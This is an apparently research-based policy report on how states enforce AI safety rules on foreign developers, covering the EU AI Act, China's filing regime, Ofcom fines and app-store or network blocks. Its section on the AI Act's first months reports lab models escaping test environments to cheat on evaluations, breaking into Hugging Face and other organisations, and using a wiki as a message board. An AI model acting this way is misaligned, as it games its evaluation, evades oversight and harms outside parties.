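# Product-based and developer-based levers for enforcing AI safety across borders

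## What the two kinds of lever are and how they reach across a border

A few companies, known as frontier labs or frontier developers, train AI models at or near the highest current capability. Most of them work in the United States or China, and people almost everywhere use their products. Concerned governments have begun to write safety rules, but a rule changes little if a developer can ignore it without consequences. A lever is a means by which a state can impose consequences for ignoring an AI safety rule. Product-based levers apply to a model, service or component, whoever makes it. For example, a state can bar an untested model from sale or stop a shipment of chips. Developer-based levers, such as prosecuting a director or blacklisting a firm, apply to a person or company, whatever they make.

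Suppose a rule requires developers to test a model for dangerous capabilities before releasing it. The tests might check whether the model can help someone make a pathogen or break into a computer network. Now consider three developers.

The home lab has its offices, staff and bank accounts in the state that made the rule. Its model is closed, so the weights (the learned numbers that, with the model's code, make up the working model) stay with the lab, and customers can use the model only as a service. The API lab is foreign, with its headquarters, staff and assets mainly outside the enforcing state. It also keeps its weights, and it sells access through an API, which lets outside software send requests to a model running on someone else's servers. The open-weight lab is also foreign, but it publishes its weights, so anyone can download the model and run it.

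Either kind of lever works against the home lab, and the state may hardly notice which one it is using. The API lab can leave a fine unpaid, but it still needs a working connection to its customers, which the state can cut. The state controls neither the open-weight lab nor every copy of its product, but it can still order intermediaries, the firms between developer and user, to refuse service. These include app stores, cloud providers and download sites.

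Many real measures mix the two kinds of lever. A fine for releasing an untested model penalizes the developer because of a product, while a block on every app of a company that turns inspectors away restricts products because of the developer's conduct.

### What a law covers and what it is enforced through

Debates about AI regulation often confuse two questions. One is whether a law covers models, uses of models, or companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue for covering companies, and their sample clause would cover any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research. The other is what the state acts against when someone breaks the law.

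Whether a law covers companies or models does not settle how a state should enforce it. A state could enforce a law on companies that spend heavily on AI by fining them, or by ordering app stores to drop their products. It could enforce a law on models above a certain size by telling cloud companies not to host them, or by prosecuting the people who released them. So even if it is better to regulate companies than models, fines may not work on a company abroad.

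### The chain from chip to user

Where a state can apply a lever depends on who controls each step between the chip and the user. The table shows this for a state with no frontier lab of its own.

| Link | Who controls it | Where they usually sit |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | A few designers, led by Nvidia, and the factories that make their chips | Designers in the United States, the most advanced factories in Taiwan |
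| Data centre | Cloud companies and the largest labs | Mostly the United States and China |
| Training | The developer | Its home country, or wherever it rents computers |
| Weights | Closed model: the developer. Open-weight model: everyone with a copy | Closed: the developer's servers. Open: everywhere |
| Hosting | Closed: the developer and its cloud partners. Open: any cloud company, download site or owner of suitable hardware | Closed: mostly abroad. Open: partly inside the enforcing state |
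| API or app | The developer, with app stores and network operators in between | Developer abroad, network operators at home, app stores abroad but often with local offices |
| User | People, companies, public bodies | Inside the enforcing state |

In *Global AI Governance—Part 2*, Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer call the countries at the top of this chain developer states. The rest are deployer states, home to businesses that adapt other people's models. They are fairly optimistic about enforcement at the bottom of the chain, because a deployer state needs no foreign help to punish a bank or hospital within its borders for using a model unlawfully. But they concede that deployers cannot remove every risk, and that enforcing rules on the few big developers abroad is much harder.

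The developer of a closed model and the developer's home government have the most control over its API. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) points out that an administrative order can withdraw such a model from foreign customers at any time and without notice. The importing state's control is cruder, since it can only block the connection from its own end.

Once a lab publishes its weights, control passes to whoever runs them, who may retrain the model. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rated twenty ways of governing models while they run and found that this retraining strips out safeguards built into the model, whereas controls on the hosting platform can survive it. Hosting is therefore the most useful point of control left to the state, though none of the twenty methods proved adequate against a government that runs the model itself.

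### Making a law for foreigners and enforcing it on them

International law gives states a lot of room to write rules that cover foreigners but very little to enforce those rules abroad. Oxman (2007), in *Jurisdiction of States*, separates the power to make rules, the power to try people for breaking them, and enforcement jurisdiction, which is the power to impose consequences by force, such as loss of liberty or property.

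States can apply their laws to conduct abroad largely because of the effects doctrine, which covers foreign acts that cause harm at home. Its classic source is the *Lotus* case of the 1920s. After a French steamer hit a Turkish one on the high seas, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that Turkey could try the French officer because the harm fell on a Turkish ship. Courts have since applied the doctrine well beyond collisions. In 2000 a French court ordered the American company Yahoo! to take steps to prevent sales of Nazi merchandise on an auction service whose servers were in the United States. The EU AI Act has a similar reach. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) notes that it covers providers in other countries if they intend their systems' output to be used in the Union.

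Oxman writes, however, that a state needs another country's consent to send agents there to arrest a person or seize property. Turkey could put the French officer on trial because he had come to Turkey. A state has no such opportunity when a lab's engineers and money stay in the lab's home country.

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act, which covers services available to British users wherever the provider is based. Griffiths (2026), in *Online Safety Act*, a letter from Ofcom to a House of Lords committee, counted 31 fines against 11 providers, worth over £7 million in total. Two providers had paid a combined £135,000, less than 2% of that total. If a company has assets in Britain, Ofcom can obtain a court debt and send bailiffs. If it has none, Ofcom must trace people and property abroad and hope that a foreign court recognises the British judgment.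 A regulator could probably collect a larger share from a large lab, since Ofcom began with small and mostly foreign services, is still pursuing the debts, and expects bigger firms to pay.

One of those debtors is 4chan, an American message board with no presence in Britain, which Ofcom fined £520,000 in March 2026. 4chan had already sued in Washington to stop the regulator, and in September a federal judge dismissed the case because Ofcom has immunity as an arm of a foreign government. The dismissal did not bring Ofcom closer to collecting the fine. *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act* (Curcio, 2026) explains that Ofcom would most likely have to collect through American courts, which have no automatic duty to enforce foreign penal judgments.

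In October Ofcom's chief executive told a House of Commons committee that if foreign courts got in the way, at some point "we have to accept that we won't be able to recover that money". *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case* (Byrne 2026) calls this an admission of defeat, but Byrne is 4chan's lawyer, and the remark was only about money. Ofcom can still ask a British court for an order that blocks a service in continuing breach or cuts off its British income. It cannot get such an order for an unpaid fine alone, though Griffiths suggested that Parliament might change this. That would create a mixed lever, because a developer's unpaid fine could lead to an order against its product.

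Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company, fits the same pattern. It responded to a Dutch fine by saying that it had no office or customers in the EU and that the decision was "unenforceable", as reported in Biometric Update's *Dutch data regulator fines Clearview AI €30M, wants personal liability for CEO*. In a joint investigation, the Greek newsroom Solomon (2025) found that by April 2025 Clearview had paid none of the roughly €100 million in penalties it faced in Europe. Experts consulted by Solomon said that EU enforcement had worked against Google, Amazon and Meta, which all have an established presence in the EU.

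### When a developer complies

A developer that cares only about money will obey a rule when obeying is cheaper than the expected price of refusing:

C < p × F + q × V

C is the cost of complying, F is the fine, and p is the chance that the state both imposes the fine and collects it. V is what the state's market is worth to the developer, and q is the chance that the state shuts the developer out and the exclusion holds. The developer's expected loss from a fine is p × F, while its expected loss from a lever on the product is mostly q × V.

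The second term also drives the Brussels Effect, in which companies follow strict EU rules worldwide to keep their European sales. *The Brussels Effect and the Limits of Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Gmeiner, 2026) stresses that any large market with strict rules could produce it, because one compliant version usually costs less to maintain than two.

The figures below are invented, in millions of dollars, except that p for the foreign labs borrows Ofcom's collection rate of about 2%.

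| | Home lab | API lab | Open-weight lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of testing, C | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Fine, F | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Chance of collecting it, p | 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Value of the market, V | 2,000 | 500 | 15 |
| Chance that exclusion holds, q | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| p × F | 160 | 4 | 4 |
| q × V | 1,800 | 300 | 3 |
| Expected price of refusing | 1,960 | 304 | 7 |
| Complies? | Yes | Yes | No |

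The API lab runs the tests, and the fine has almost no effect on that decision. The lab would keep complying until q fell to about 5%, so even a partly effective block would be enough.

The open-weight lab has little to lose. People who download its model pay it nothing, so V is small, and q is low because copies survive any order against the original. Even if exclusion were certain, the price of refusing would rise only to 19, short of 30. Raising the fine alone would work only if it passed $1.35 billion, and the bigger the fine, the harder the lab's home government is likely to fight it. The lab would comply if it opened a local office with assets to seize and p rose to 14%. Some open-weight developers also sell a hosted service, and for them V could be much larger than 15.

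The condition also has to account for the number of states involved, because a lab pays for testing once but the price of refusing adds up across states. With five states like this one, the open-weight lab's price of refusing would be 35, and it would give in. Hacker and colleagues conclude by a different argument that deployer states can influence developers only if the states cooperate, in their view through shared technical standards.

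Strictly, q should count only exclusion caused by disobedience. If a state would ban a lab's model because of its country of origin, whatever the tests showed, the lab gains nothing by testing and q × V is zero. Some developers publish for prestige or because their government wants them to, and may not make this calculation at all.

### Five tests for a lever

One test of a lever is its reach, meaning whether the state can use it against a developer or product beyond its border, and through whom. The developer's assets limit a fine's reach. An order to a domestic cloud company applies to a foreign model wherever that company runs it.

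Levers can act before training, before release or after release. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests making access to the newest AI chips conditional on joining a safety regime, which would act before training starts. A market-entry test acts before release. Levers that act later can still be useful against an API, because somebody can switch it off. If the weights are published, the state can run the tests itself, but it cannot recall the copies if the results are bad. Speed also matters, and Griffiths conceded that Ofcom's court-led blocking process is not quick.

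A product-based lever can restrict an unsafe model without restricting the developer's other products. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* notes that no one can enforce a rule about a category of product without a way to tell which products belong in it. Open weights make this harder, since anyone can alter a model and rename it. A blacklist avoids the problem by naming a company, but it also restricts that company's harmless products.

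How easy a law is to evade depends partly on how it defines the models it covers. Several laws single out models by the computing power used to train them, and *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that such a threshold gives developers a strong incentive to stay below it. Ansari lists ways to do so, including fine-tuning a smaller model and letting a model compute for longer each time someone uses it. Blocking websites also leaves gaps, because Ofcom cannot seek an order against a site that has shut out British users, even if the site could easily let them back in, and mirror sites appear under new addresses.

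The last test is whether a lever has side effects, some of which can weaken the lever itself. *Red Teaming AI Policy* quotes a prediction that burdensome British rules would push hosting companies to move their servers abroad, which would leave Britain with fewer intermediaries to regulate. Other governments may also respond. Oxman describes blocking statutes, which forbid a country's nationals to cooperate in enforcing foreign laws, and clawback statutes, which let a company recover in its own courts what it paid under a foreign judgment that overstepped international law. A developer protected by a clawback statute may therefore be able to recover a fine it has already paid.

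## Rules a model must meet before it may be offered in a market

Governments have long set conditions for selling medicines, cars and toys, and foreign manufacturers meet them because they want the customers. The European Union and China now set conditions for AI models too. These apply once a developer offers its model to the public there, wherever the developer is based. China checks most public services before they launch, while the EU lets developers launch without prior approval and checks afterwards.

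### How the EU rules reach a foreign developer

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) has a chapter on general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can do many different tasks. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces this chapter itself through its AI Office. The duties fall on a model's provider, which for the big models is the lab that trained it. They depend on the provider placing the model on the market, which means supplying it in the Union for the first time as part of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. A lab in San Francisco or Hangzhou does this when it sells API access to a customer in Lisbon, and can also do it by letting Europeans download its weights for free. The Commission's question-and-answer document, *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, confirms that the duties also apply to providers outside the Union.

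A developer cannot easily escape a rule triggered by offering a model in a market by moving work abroad. *AI regulation*, by Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, describes how Google avoided liability under EU copyright law by scanning the books for Google Books in the United States, where copyright law has a fair-use defence. Only the scanning could have made Google liable in the EU, so it could still show extracts to European readers. A lab can likewise train its model wherever it wants, but it can escape a rule on offering models in Europe only by no longer supplying European customers.

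Before a foreign provider places a model on the market, it must appoint a representative established in the Union. The representative checks that the provider has drawn up the required documents, keeps a copy for ten years and answers the AI Office's questions. If the representative has reason to think the provider is breaking the rules, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. The Commission therefore has a contact in the Union for a foreign lab, but fines fall on the provider rather than the representative.

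### What the provider has to do

The duties depend on whether the model is open-source and whether it poses systemic risk. A model counts as open-source if its licence lets people use, change and share it, and the developer publishes the weights along with information about the model's architecture and use. A model poses systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It is presumed to meet this condition if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, and the Commission can also designate models trained with less. Providers must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the condition, but they may argue that the presumption is wrong for their model.

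| Duty | Ordinary closed model | Ordinary open-source model | Systemic-risk model, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the AI Office | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for firms that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representative in the EU, if the provider is foreign | Yes | No | Yes |
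| Testing, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

On paper, developers of the strongest open-weight models have the same duties as developers of the strongest closed ones. Below the systemic-risk threshold, the open-weight exemption means that the developers the Commission will find hardest to contact do not have to appoint a representative.

The Commission also has to trust much of what providers tell it. In the opinion piece *Free, Open, and Untouchable?*, Cerqueira Da Costa (2026) points out that providers themselves declare that their models are open-source and that their training runs stayed under the threshold. Cerqueira Da Costa doubts that regulators have the tools to check either statement.

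### From an information request to a recall

No EU body approves a model before release, but the Commission has a series of powers over models already on the market. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes these powers as designed to escalate.

Under Article 91, the Commission can demand documents and information, such as the technical file or the developer's own test reports. Under Article 92, it can then evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can do this if the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, for instance after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a body of 60 outside experts. The provider must give access through an API or other technical means, and the Commission can ask for source code.

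Article 93 allows the Commission to require a provider to meet its obligations, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These are formally "requests", but the Commission can fine a provider that refuses one. Before making a request, the AI Office may open a structured dialogue, in which the provider can offer commitments. The Commission can make those binding and close the matter, much as it does in competition cases. According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission can order a provider to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. An order to restrict, withdraw or recall a model only has to be "necessary and appropriate", a difference that could matter in an emergency.

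For a closed model, any of these three orders effectively requires the developer to limit or switch off its European service. If the developer has published the weights, it cannot switch off the copies, and the Commission would have to turn to the sites that host them.

The last power, in Article 101, is a fine of up to 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million ceiling applies to providers with a turnover below €500 million. Christoph calculates that for Alphabet, Google's parent, 3% would be more than €9 billion. Christoph also gives a lower ceiling, of 1% or €7.5 million, for ignoring an information request or refusing access to a model, but Article 101 has no such tier. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026), a German account of the Commission's powers, correctly lists a false answer or a refusal of access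 alongside the other breaches.

The Act is therefore a mixed lever, acting on both the product and the developer. It applies only if a lab offers a product in Europe. The Commission can then order the lab to restrict or recall the product, and it can fine the lab based on its worldwide revenue, including revenue from products unrelated to the model. In terms of the earlier formula, the Commission can threaten both F and V. V is more useful against a foreign lab with an API, but orders under Article 93 go only to the provider, so if the lab refuses to switch off its European service, the Commission needs somebody else to do it.

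### The first four months

The European Commission's enforcement powers under the AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026 (*Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). By then, the duties had applied for a year to models placed on the market on or after 2 August 2025. Providers of older models generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm WSGR.

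The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers in the EU. Mätzler writes that the office had been very cooperative until then. The letters were titled "Simple request for information", and providers of systemic-risk models got extra questions. If a company ignores the first letter, the Commission can send a second, and only then does the company risk a fine for silence, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

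A European Commission spokesman said that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received information requests, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that these companies were asked about copyright because they had not published the required summary of training data or had not answered informal queries. The safety questions went to some developers of the most advanced models. Virkkunen did not say how many, but said that not every provider got them because the Commission was already in close contact with several.

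The Commission has not named the recipients of its letters, so outsiders cannot be sure whether Chinese labs were among them. The mention of "Asia" would be consistent with that. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports a remark by Virkkunen on 9 October that would also fit, that the first requests went to providers of the most advanced models around the world. Some Chinese labs probably received the copyright letters, though this is only an inference from how rarely they disclose their training data.

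The most serious cases so far involve two American labs. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing AI models. According to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), the models used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet so they could cheat on their evaluation. Anthropic then said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

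Both labs gave the Commission documents voluntarily. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported in October that the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. The Scientific Panel held a special meeting on the loss-of-control incidents on 9 October, according to the European Commission. In November, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and what the labs had changed since, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

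The next step would be formal proceedings, which Bloomberg reported on 4 December could open that month or slip to January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a Commission spokesperson's response that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. So after four months the Commission has publicly used only the first of its powers, requesting information, although its spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters in September that "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Christoph compares this with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, under which the Commission opened its first proceedings within months but fined nobody in the first year.

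Foreign labs have still shown some signs of cooperation. Cornelißen records that OpenAI filed an incident report with the Commission after its agents used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board, and that the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing the newest models of both OpenAI and Anthropic by 10 September. The Act requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", but Regnier would not say when OpenAI's report had arrived. OpenAI's leadership reportedly knew about the wiki weeks before the company confirmed it in public.

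The AI Office has few people to follow this up. In June Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). A month later Stan put the staff of the unit that evaluates models at 36. Either figure is little more than one person for each company that received a letter, and the same people would also have to do any testing of models. Christoph cites a recommendation from the think tank Pour Demain that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

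Pour Demain and other groups have since asked EU leaders, in an open letter that Uuk describes, to use the full range of powers, up to market removal and fines. They also want the EU to be able to verify what providers tell it about matters such as computing power and test results. This second request may be more important, because the AI Office can fine a lab for a false answer only if it finds out that the answer is false.

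### Whether the Act covers a model still in testing

OpenAI and Anthropic may have a good defence, because the Act does not apply to research, testing or development work on a model before its provider places it on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. Constantin reports that lawyers quoted in October said the Commission therefore cannot act on the incidents. But Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

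The Commission can cite Article 55, which requires providers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. The reference to development would have little effect if everything that happens in development were exempt. The labs can reply that Article 55 applies only once a provider has placed the model on the market. On their reading, a provider must account for how it built a model it sells, but has no obligations under the article for experiments on a model it has never sold.

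How well the exemption fits therefore depends largely on which models escaped. Stan describes one of the OpenAI models as the company's flagship, Sol. If Sol was already available in Europe, testing it was not pre-release testing, and the exemption fits badly. If the lab was testing an unreleased successor, the exemption fits rather well, at least until the successor goes on sale.

Another possible argument for the Commission looks weaker. It is that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the break-in at Hugging Face happened in the real world. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data, and OpenAI did not intend its models to enter Hugging Face.

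Even if the labs' research is exempt, it must still comply with the rest of EU law, and accident victims can complain to the police. The safety rules have a more serious gap. A lab can train a model, use it heavily in its own research and never offer it to anyone in Europe. That model could be more dangerous than any on the market, but a rule triggered by market entry would probably not apply to it.

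### China's filing system

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, and six other government bodies issued interim measures on generative AI services that took effect in August 2023. The measures cover anyone who offers such a service to the public in mainland China, including from abroad. If the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, a category that includes most public chatbots, the provider must carry out a security assessment and file with the regulator before launching it.

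A 2024 technical standard describes the assessment. The provider builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and draws at least 1,000 at random, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it ought to answer. The 5% limit stops a developer from passing with a model that refuses everything. Most of the risks on the standard's list concern political content, discrimination, commercial misconduct and the infringement of other people's rights. They have little in common with the dangerous capabilities that providers of systemic-risk models must test for in Europe.

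The registration system succeeds in making developers act before release. The regulator had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025. Chinese labs have strong reason to file because their staff, servers and customers are within the regulator's reach.

China's interim measures let the regulator arrange network blocks on foreign services that break the rules. The 2024 standard also requires a company that builds its service on another company's model to use one that has already been filed, so it can't build on an unfiled foreign model. None of the leading American chatbots had appeared on the published filing lists by early 2025. Apple used OpenAI's technology for some of its AI features elsewhere but turned to Alibaba for the iPhones it sells in China.

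The filing rules only partly explain the absence of foreign models from China, since OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in mainland China anyway. China's regime shapes what Chinese labs release and keeps foreign models out of Chinese products, but there is little sign that it has changed how any foreign lab builds its models. Like the EU's rules, it fails to cover developers who offer nothing to the public.

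### Do firms apply EU rules worldwide?

The EU also hopes that the Brussels Effect will extend the Act's influence beyond its own market. The best evidence of this effect is the list of companies that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out how providers can meet their duties. Christoph notes that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI all signed. Some of their commitments are bound to have worldwide effect. There is no separate European copy of a model to test, so if a lab tests for dangerous capabilities to satisfy the EU, users in Brazil benefit too.

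It is harder to show that the EU caused any of this. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all published safety frameworks before the Act's duties applied, so signing the code of practice may not have required them to change much. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, included no Chinese lab. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act, and Christoph points out that they can expect to receive more information requests than signatories will. This is a fairly mild incentive to sign for a company that has already decided it doesn't need the Commission's goodwill.

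Companies can also respond to strict rules by leaving a market or entering it late. Google launched its Bard chatbot in the EU about four months after the United States and Britain, following questions from Ireland's data protection regulator. Apple held back its AI features on European iPhones until the spring of 2025 and blamed the EU's competition rules for digital platforms. Meta has declined to release some of its multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU. Cerqueira Da Costa attributes that decision to data protection law, and adds that Europeans can still get the models from Ollama, a service for downloading open models. These cases show that large companies will sometimes accept a delay or a smaller market to avoid a European rule, but none was mainly about the AI Act, so they cannot show how labs will respond to it.

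Lancieri and colleagues predict a patchwork of national AI regimes with occasional cooperation, rather than a Brussels Effect. They model regulation as a repeated game in which companies comply, withdraw, or evade the rules by moving their work somewhere more lenient, and governments respond by extending their laws abroad or by giving up. They argue that AI matters too much to other governments for any one power to write the rules. Their forecast rests on theory and on earlier fights over competition, privacy and copyright, and the Act has had too little enforcement so far to test it.

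The worst results for the EU come from open-weight models. Cerqueira Da Costa reports that 97% of Chinese open-source models have permissive licences and 88% are accessible in the EU, but only 12% disclose basic information about their training data. The open-source exemption does not remove the duty to publish a summary of training data. The figures need some caution because Cerqueira Da Costa does not say where they come from, they date from before the Commission could enforce the rules, and providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. Even so, a gap of that size suggests that many developers saw no reason to hurry.

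Cerqueira Da Costa's explanation fits the earlier example of the open-weight lab, which had almost no revenue to lose. Cerqueira Da Costa also says that DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi are entirely beyond the EU's reach, which is too strong, at least for Qwen. Qwen belongs to Alibaba, whose shopping site AliExpress sells to Europeans on such a scale that the Commission has already opened proceedings against it under the Digital Services Act.

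## App stores, network blocks and bans on official use

If a foreign lab ignores an order to withdraw its model, a government can still act through app stores and network operators. Apple and Google, which run the main app stores, have offices and revenue in almost every country, and phone and broadband networks are local. Governments can also stop using the product themselves.

### How these measures work

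To force an intermediary to block or remove a service, a regulator needs a law that the service has broken and power over the intermediary. A data protection authority, for example, may be able to declare a foreign chatbot unlawful without being able to make Apple remove it, in which case it can only ask.

Delisting hides an app from one country's version of the store. New users can't install it, but people who already have the app can keep using it without updates, and the website still works. In a network block, operators stop their customers' devices from reaching the service's servers. This can disable both the website and installed apps, although people can get past it by routing their traffic through another country. A ban on official use covers only the government's own staff, devices and contracts, but a government can impose one without anyone else's cooperation.

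Since 2025, governments have used all of these measures against two chatbots, DeepSeek and Grok. DeepSeek comes from a Chinese lab of the same name, and Grok comes from Elon Musk's company xAI, which also built it into the social network X.

| Measure | Date | Legal ground | What the company changed | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy orders DeepSeek to stop handling Italians' data | 30 January 2025 | EU data protection law | Withdrew its app from Italian stores, later rewrote its European privacy policy | Still in force in January 2026 |
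| South Korea has DeepSeek suspend downloads | 15 February 2025 | Korean privacy law | Korean privacy policy, opt-out from training, age checks, end of some data transfers | Ended 28 April 2025, inspections continue |
| Berlin reports DeepSeek's app to Apple and Google | 27 June 2025 | EU data protection law, through the Digital Services Act | Nothing | App still in German stores in January 2026 |
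| US civilian agencies must remove DeepSeek | Dated 24 July 2026, published in October | Federal procurement law | Nothing reported | In force |
| Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines block Grok | From 10 January 2026 | Mainly rules on illegal online content | Limits on sexualised images of real people | All lifted by early February 2026 |

### DeepSeek in Italy, South Korea and Germany

Italy's data protection regulator, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, wrote to DeepSeek on 28 January 2025 to ask what data its chatbot collected and whether it stored the data in China. DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market, had removed its app from Italian stores, and was not subject to EU data protection law. The regulator found that the app was gone, but that the website still worked and registered users could log in (*Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025*,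 2025). It decided that DeepSeek was plainly serving Italians and, on 30 January, ordered it to stop processing their data.

The regulator issued the order quickly because the breaches were easy to prove. DeepSeek had published its privacy policy only in English, had no representative in the EU, and had not answered the regulator's main questions. But the regulator addressed the order to two DeepSeek companies in China and gave network operators no instructions, so the order's effect depended largely on DeepSeek's compliance.

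In *DeepSeek One Year Later*, a survey of how regulators responded, Christakis and Raj (2026) found that the Italian order was still in force after a year. DeepSeek added European terms to its privacy policy within about two weeks, but it did not appoint an EU representative until the end of May, a week after the Greek regulator ordered it to. It did cooperate with Italy's competition authority, which closed a separate case in January 2026 after DeepSeek promised clearer warnings that its chatbot can make things up.

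In South Korea, DeepSeek conceded within days that it had neglected Korean law when it launched. About 1.2 million people there were using it on smartphones in late January, according to the Associated Press' *South Korea pauses downloads of DeepSeek's AI apps due to privacy concerns* (2025). The privacy regulator found that the app was sending users' prompts, without their consent, to Volcano, a subsidiary of TikTok's Chinese owner ByteDance. The regulator recommended a suspension, and DeepSeek removed the app from Korean app stores on 15 February. The Korea Times (2025) reported that the website and installed apps kept working, so the suspension prevented new installations but did little to protect existing users.

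The regulator published its findings on 24 April. Radio Free Asia's *China's DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025) reports that the regulator's recommendations would have the same force as a formal correction order if DeepSeek accepted them within ten days. DeepSeek could then decide when it was ready to return, and it returned on 28 April. An official said in The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* that the regulator had not yet verified whether the prompts already sent to Volcano had been deleted.

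Christakis and Raj offer several reasons why DeepSeek treated the two countries differently. The Korean regulator was known for severity and had once ordered a company to destroy AI models trained on unlawfully obtained data. Korea also had stricter rules on local representatives, and DeepSeek may have valued the Korean market more than any single European one. They add that DeepSeek reportedly had fewer than 200 staff and faced regulators in a dozen countries at once, so overload may explain some of the delay in Europe.

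Italy's experience with OpenAI supports the explanation about market value. When the same regulator restricted ChatGPT in March 2023, OpenAI, which wanted Italian customers, made the changes the regulator wanted, and ChatGPT was available again within weeks. The regulator also fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, but the fine has so far achieved nothing. A court annulled it in March 2026 on jurisdictional grounds, according to Sun (2026), in *Top 10 enforcement patterns in AI regulation*.

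In May 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner asked DeepSeek to withdraw its app in Germany or make its data transfers lawful. DeepSeek did neither, so the commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under Article 16 of the Digital Services Act, which lets anyone notify a platform of illegal material (Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection, 2025). The companies had to review the notice but did not have to agree with it, and both left the app in place.

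Apple and Google may have had defensible legal reasons for not acting on the commissioner's notice about DeepSeek. Christakis argues that the commissioner relied on the wrong part of EU law, because the rules on transferring data abroad do not cover a foreign company that collects data directly from its users. DeepSeek might still have broken other provisions. But the commissioner was asking the two companies to settle a question that specialists dispute, and neither risked much by declining.

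### Grok's sexualised images

In the first days of 2026, large numbers of people used Grok to make sexual images of real women, and in some cases children, without their consent. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, Malaysia blocked it the next day, and the Philippines did so within the week. Malaysia's regulator had already sent two notices to X and xAI, and said the companies' replies relied mainly on users to report abuse.

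X first limited image generation to paying subscribers. It then announced that Grok would no longer edit photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing. The Philippines and Malaysia restored access before the end of January, and Indonesia did so with conditions on 1 February.

The blocks were not the only pressure on xAI. Britain's Ofcom had opened an investigation into X, California's attorney general had opened one into xAI, and the European Commission had ordered X to preserve its documents about Grok. People in Malaysia also soon reported that they could get round the block there, and Grok kept answering users inside X, which stayed online. Even so, three countries with little power over xAI's staff or assets imposed blocks within days and could offer to lift them in exchange for specific changes.

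American senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores, but the companies kept them. As in Berlin, there was no penalty for refusing the request.

Several regulators found that their laws did not fit chatbots. Sun reports that Ofcom considered xAI outside its jurisdiction because Grok does not let users share content with each other. Ofcom could investigate X, where the images circulated, but not the separate Grok app. Brazil's authorities issued joint recommendations and concluded in February that X's corrections were insufficient. Canada's privacy commissioner found in June that Grok's image generator had violated privacy law.

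The EU has since filled part of the gap with a rule about the product itself, a ban on apps that generate sexual deepfakes. The ban took effect on 2 December, according to Euronews' *Ue, entra in vigore il divieto di app che generano deepfake* (2026). Smaller services may be easier to push out. In June Australia's online safety regulator said another three "nudifying" services had left the country under pressure from regulators.

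### When the government is the customer

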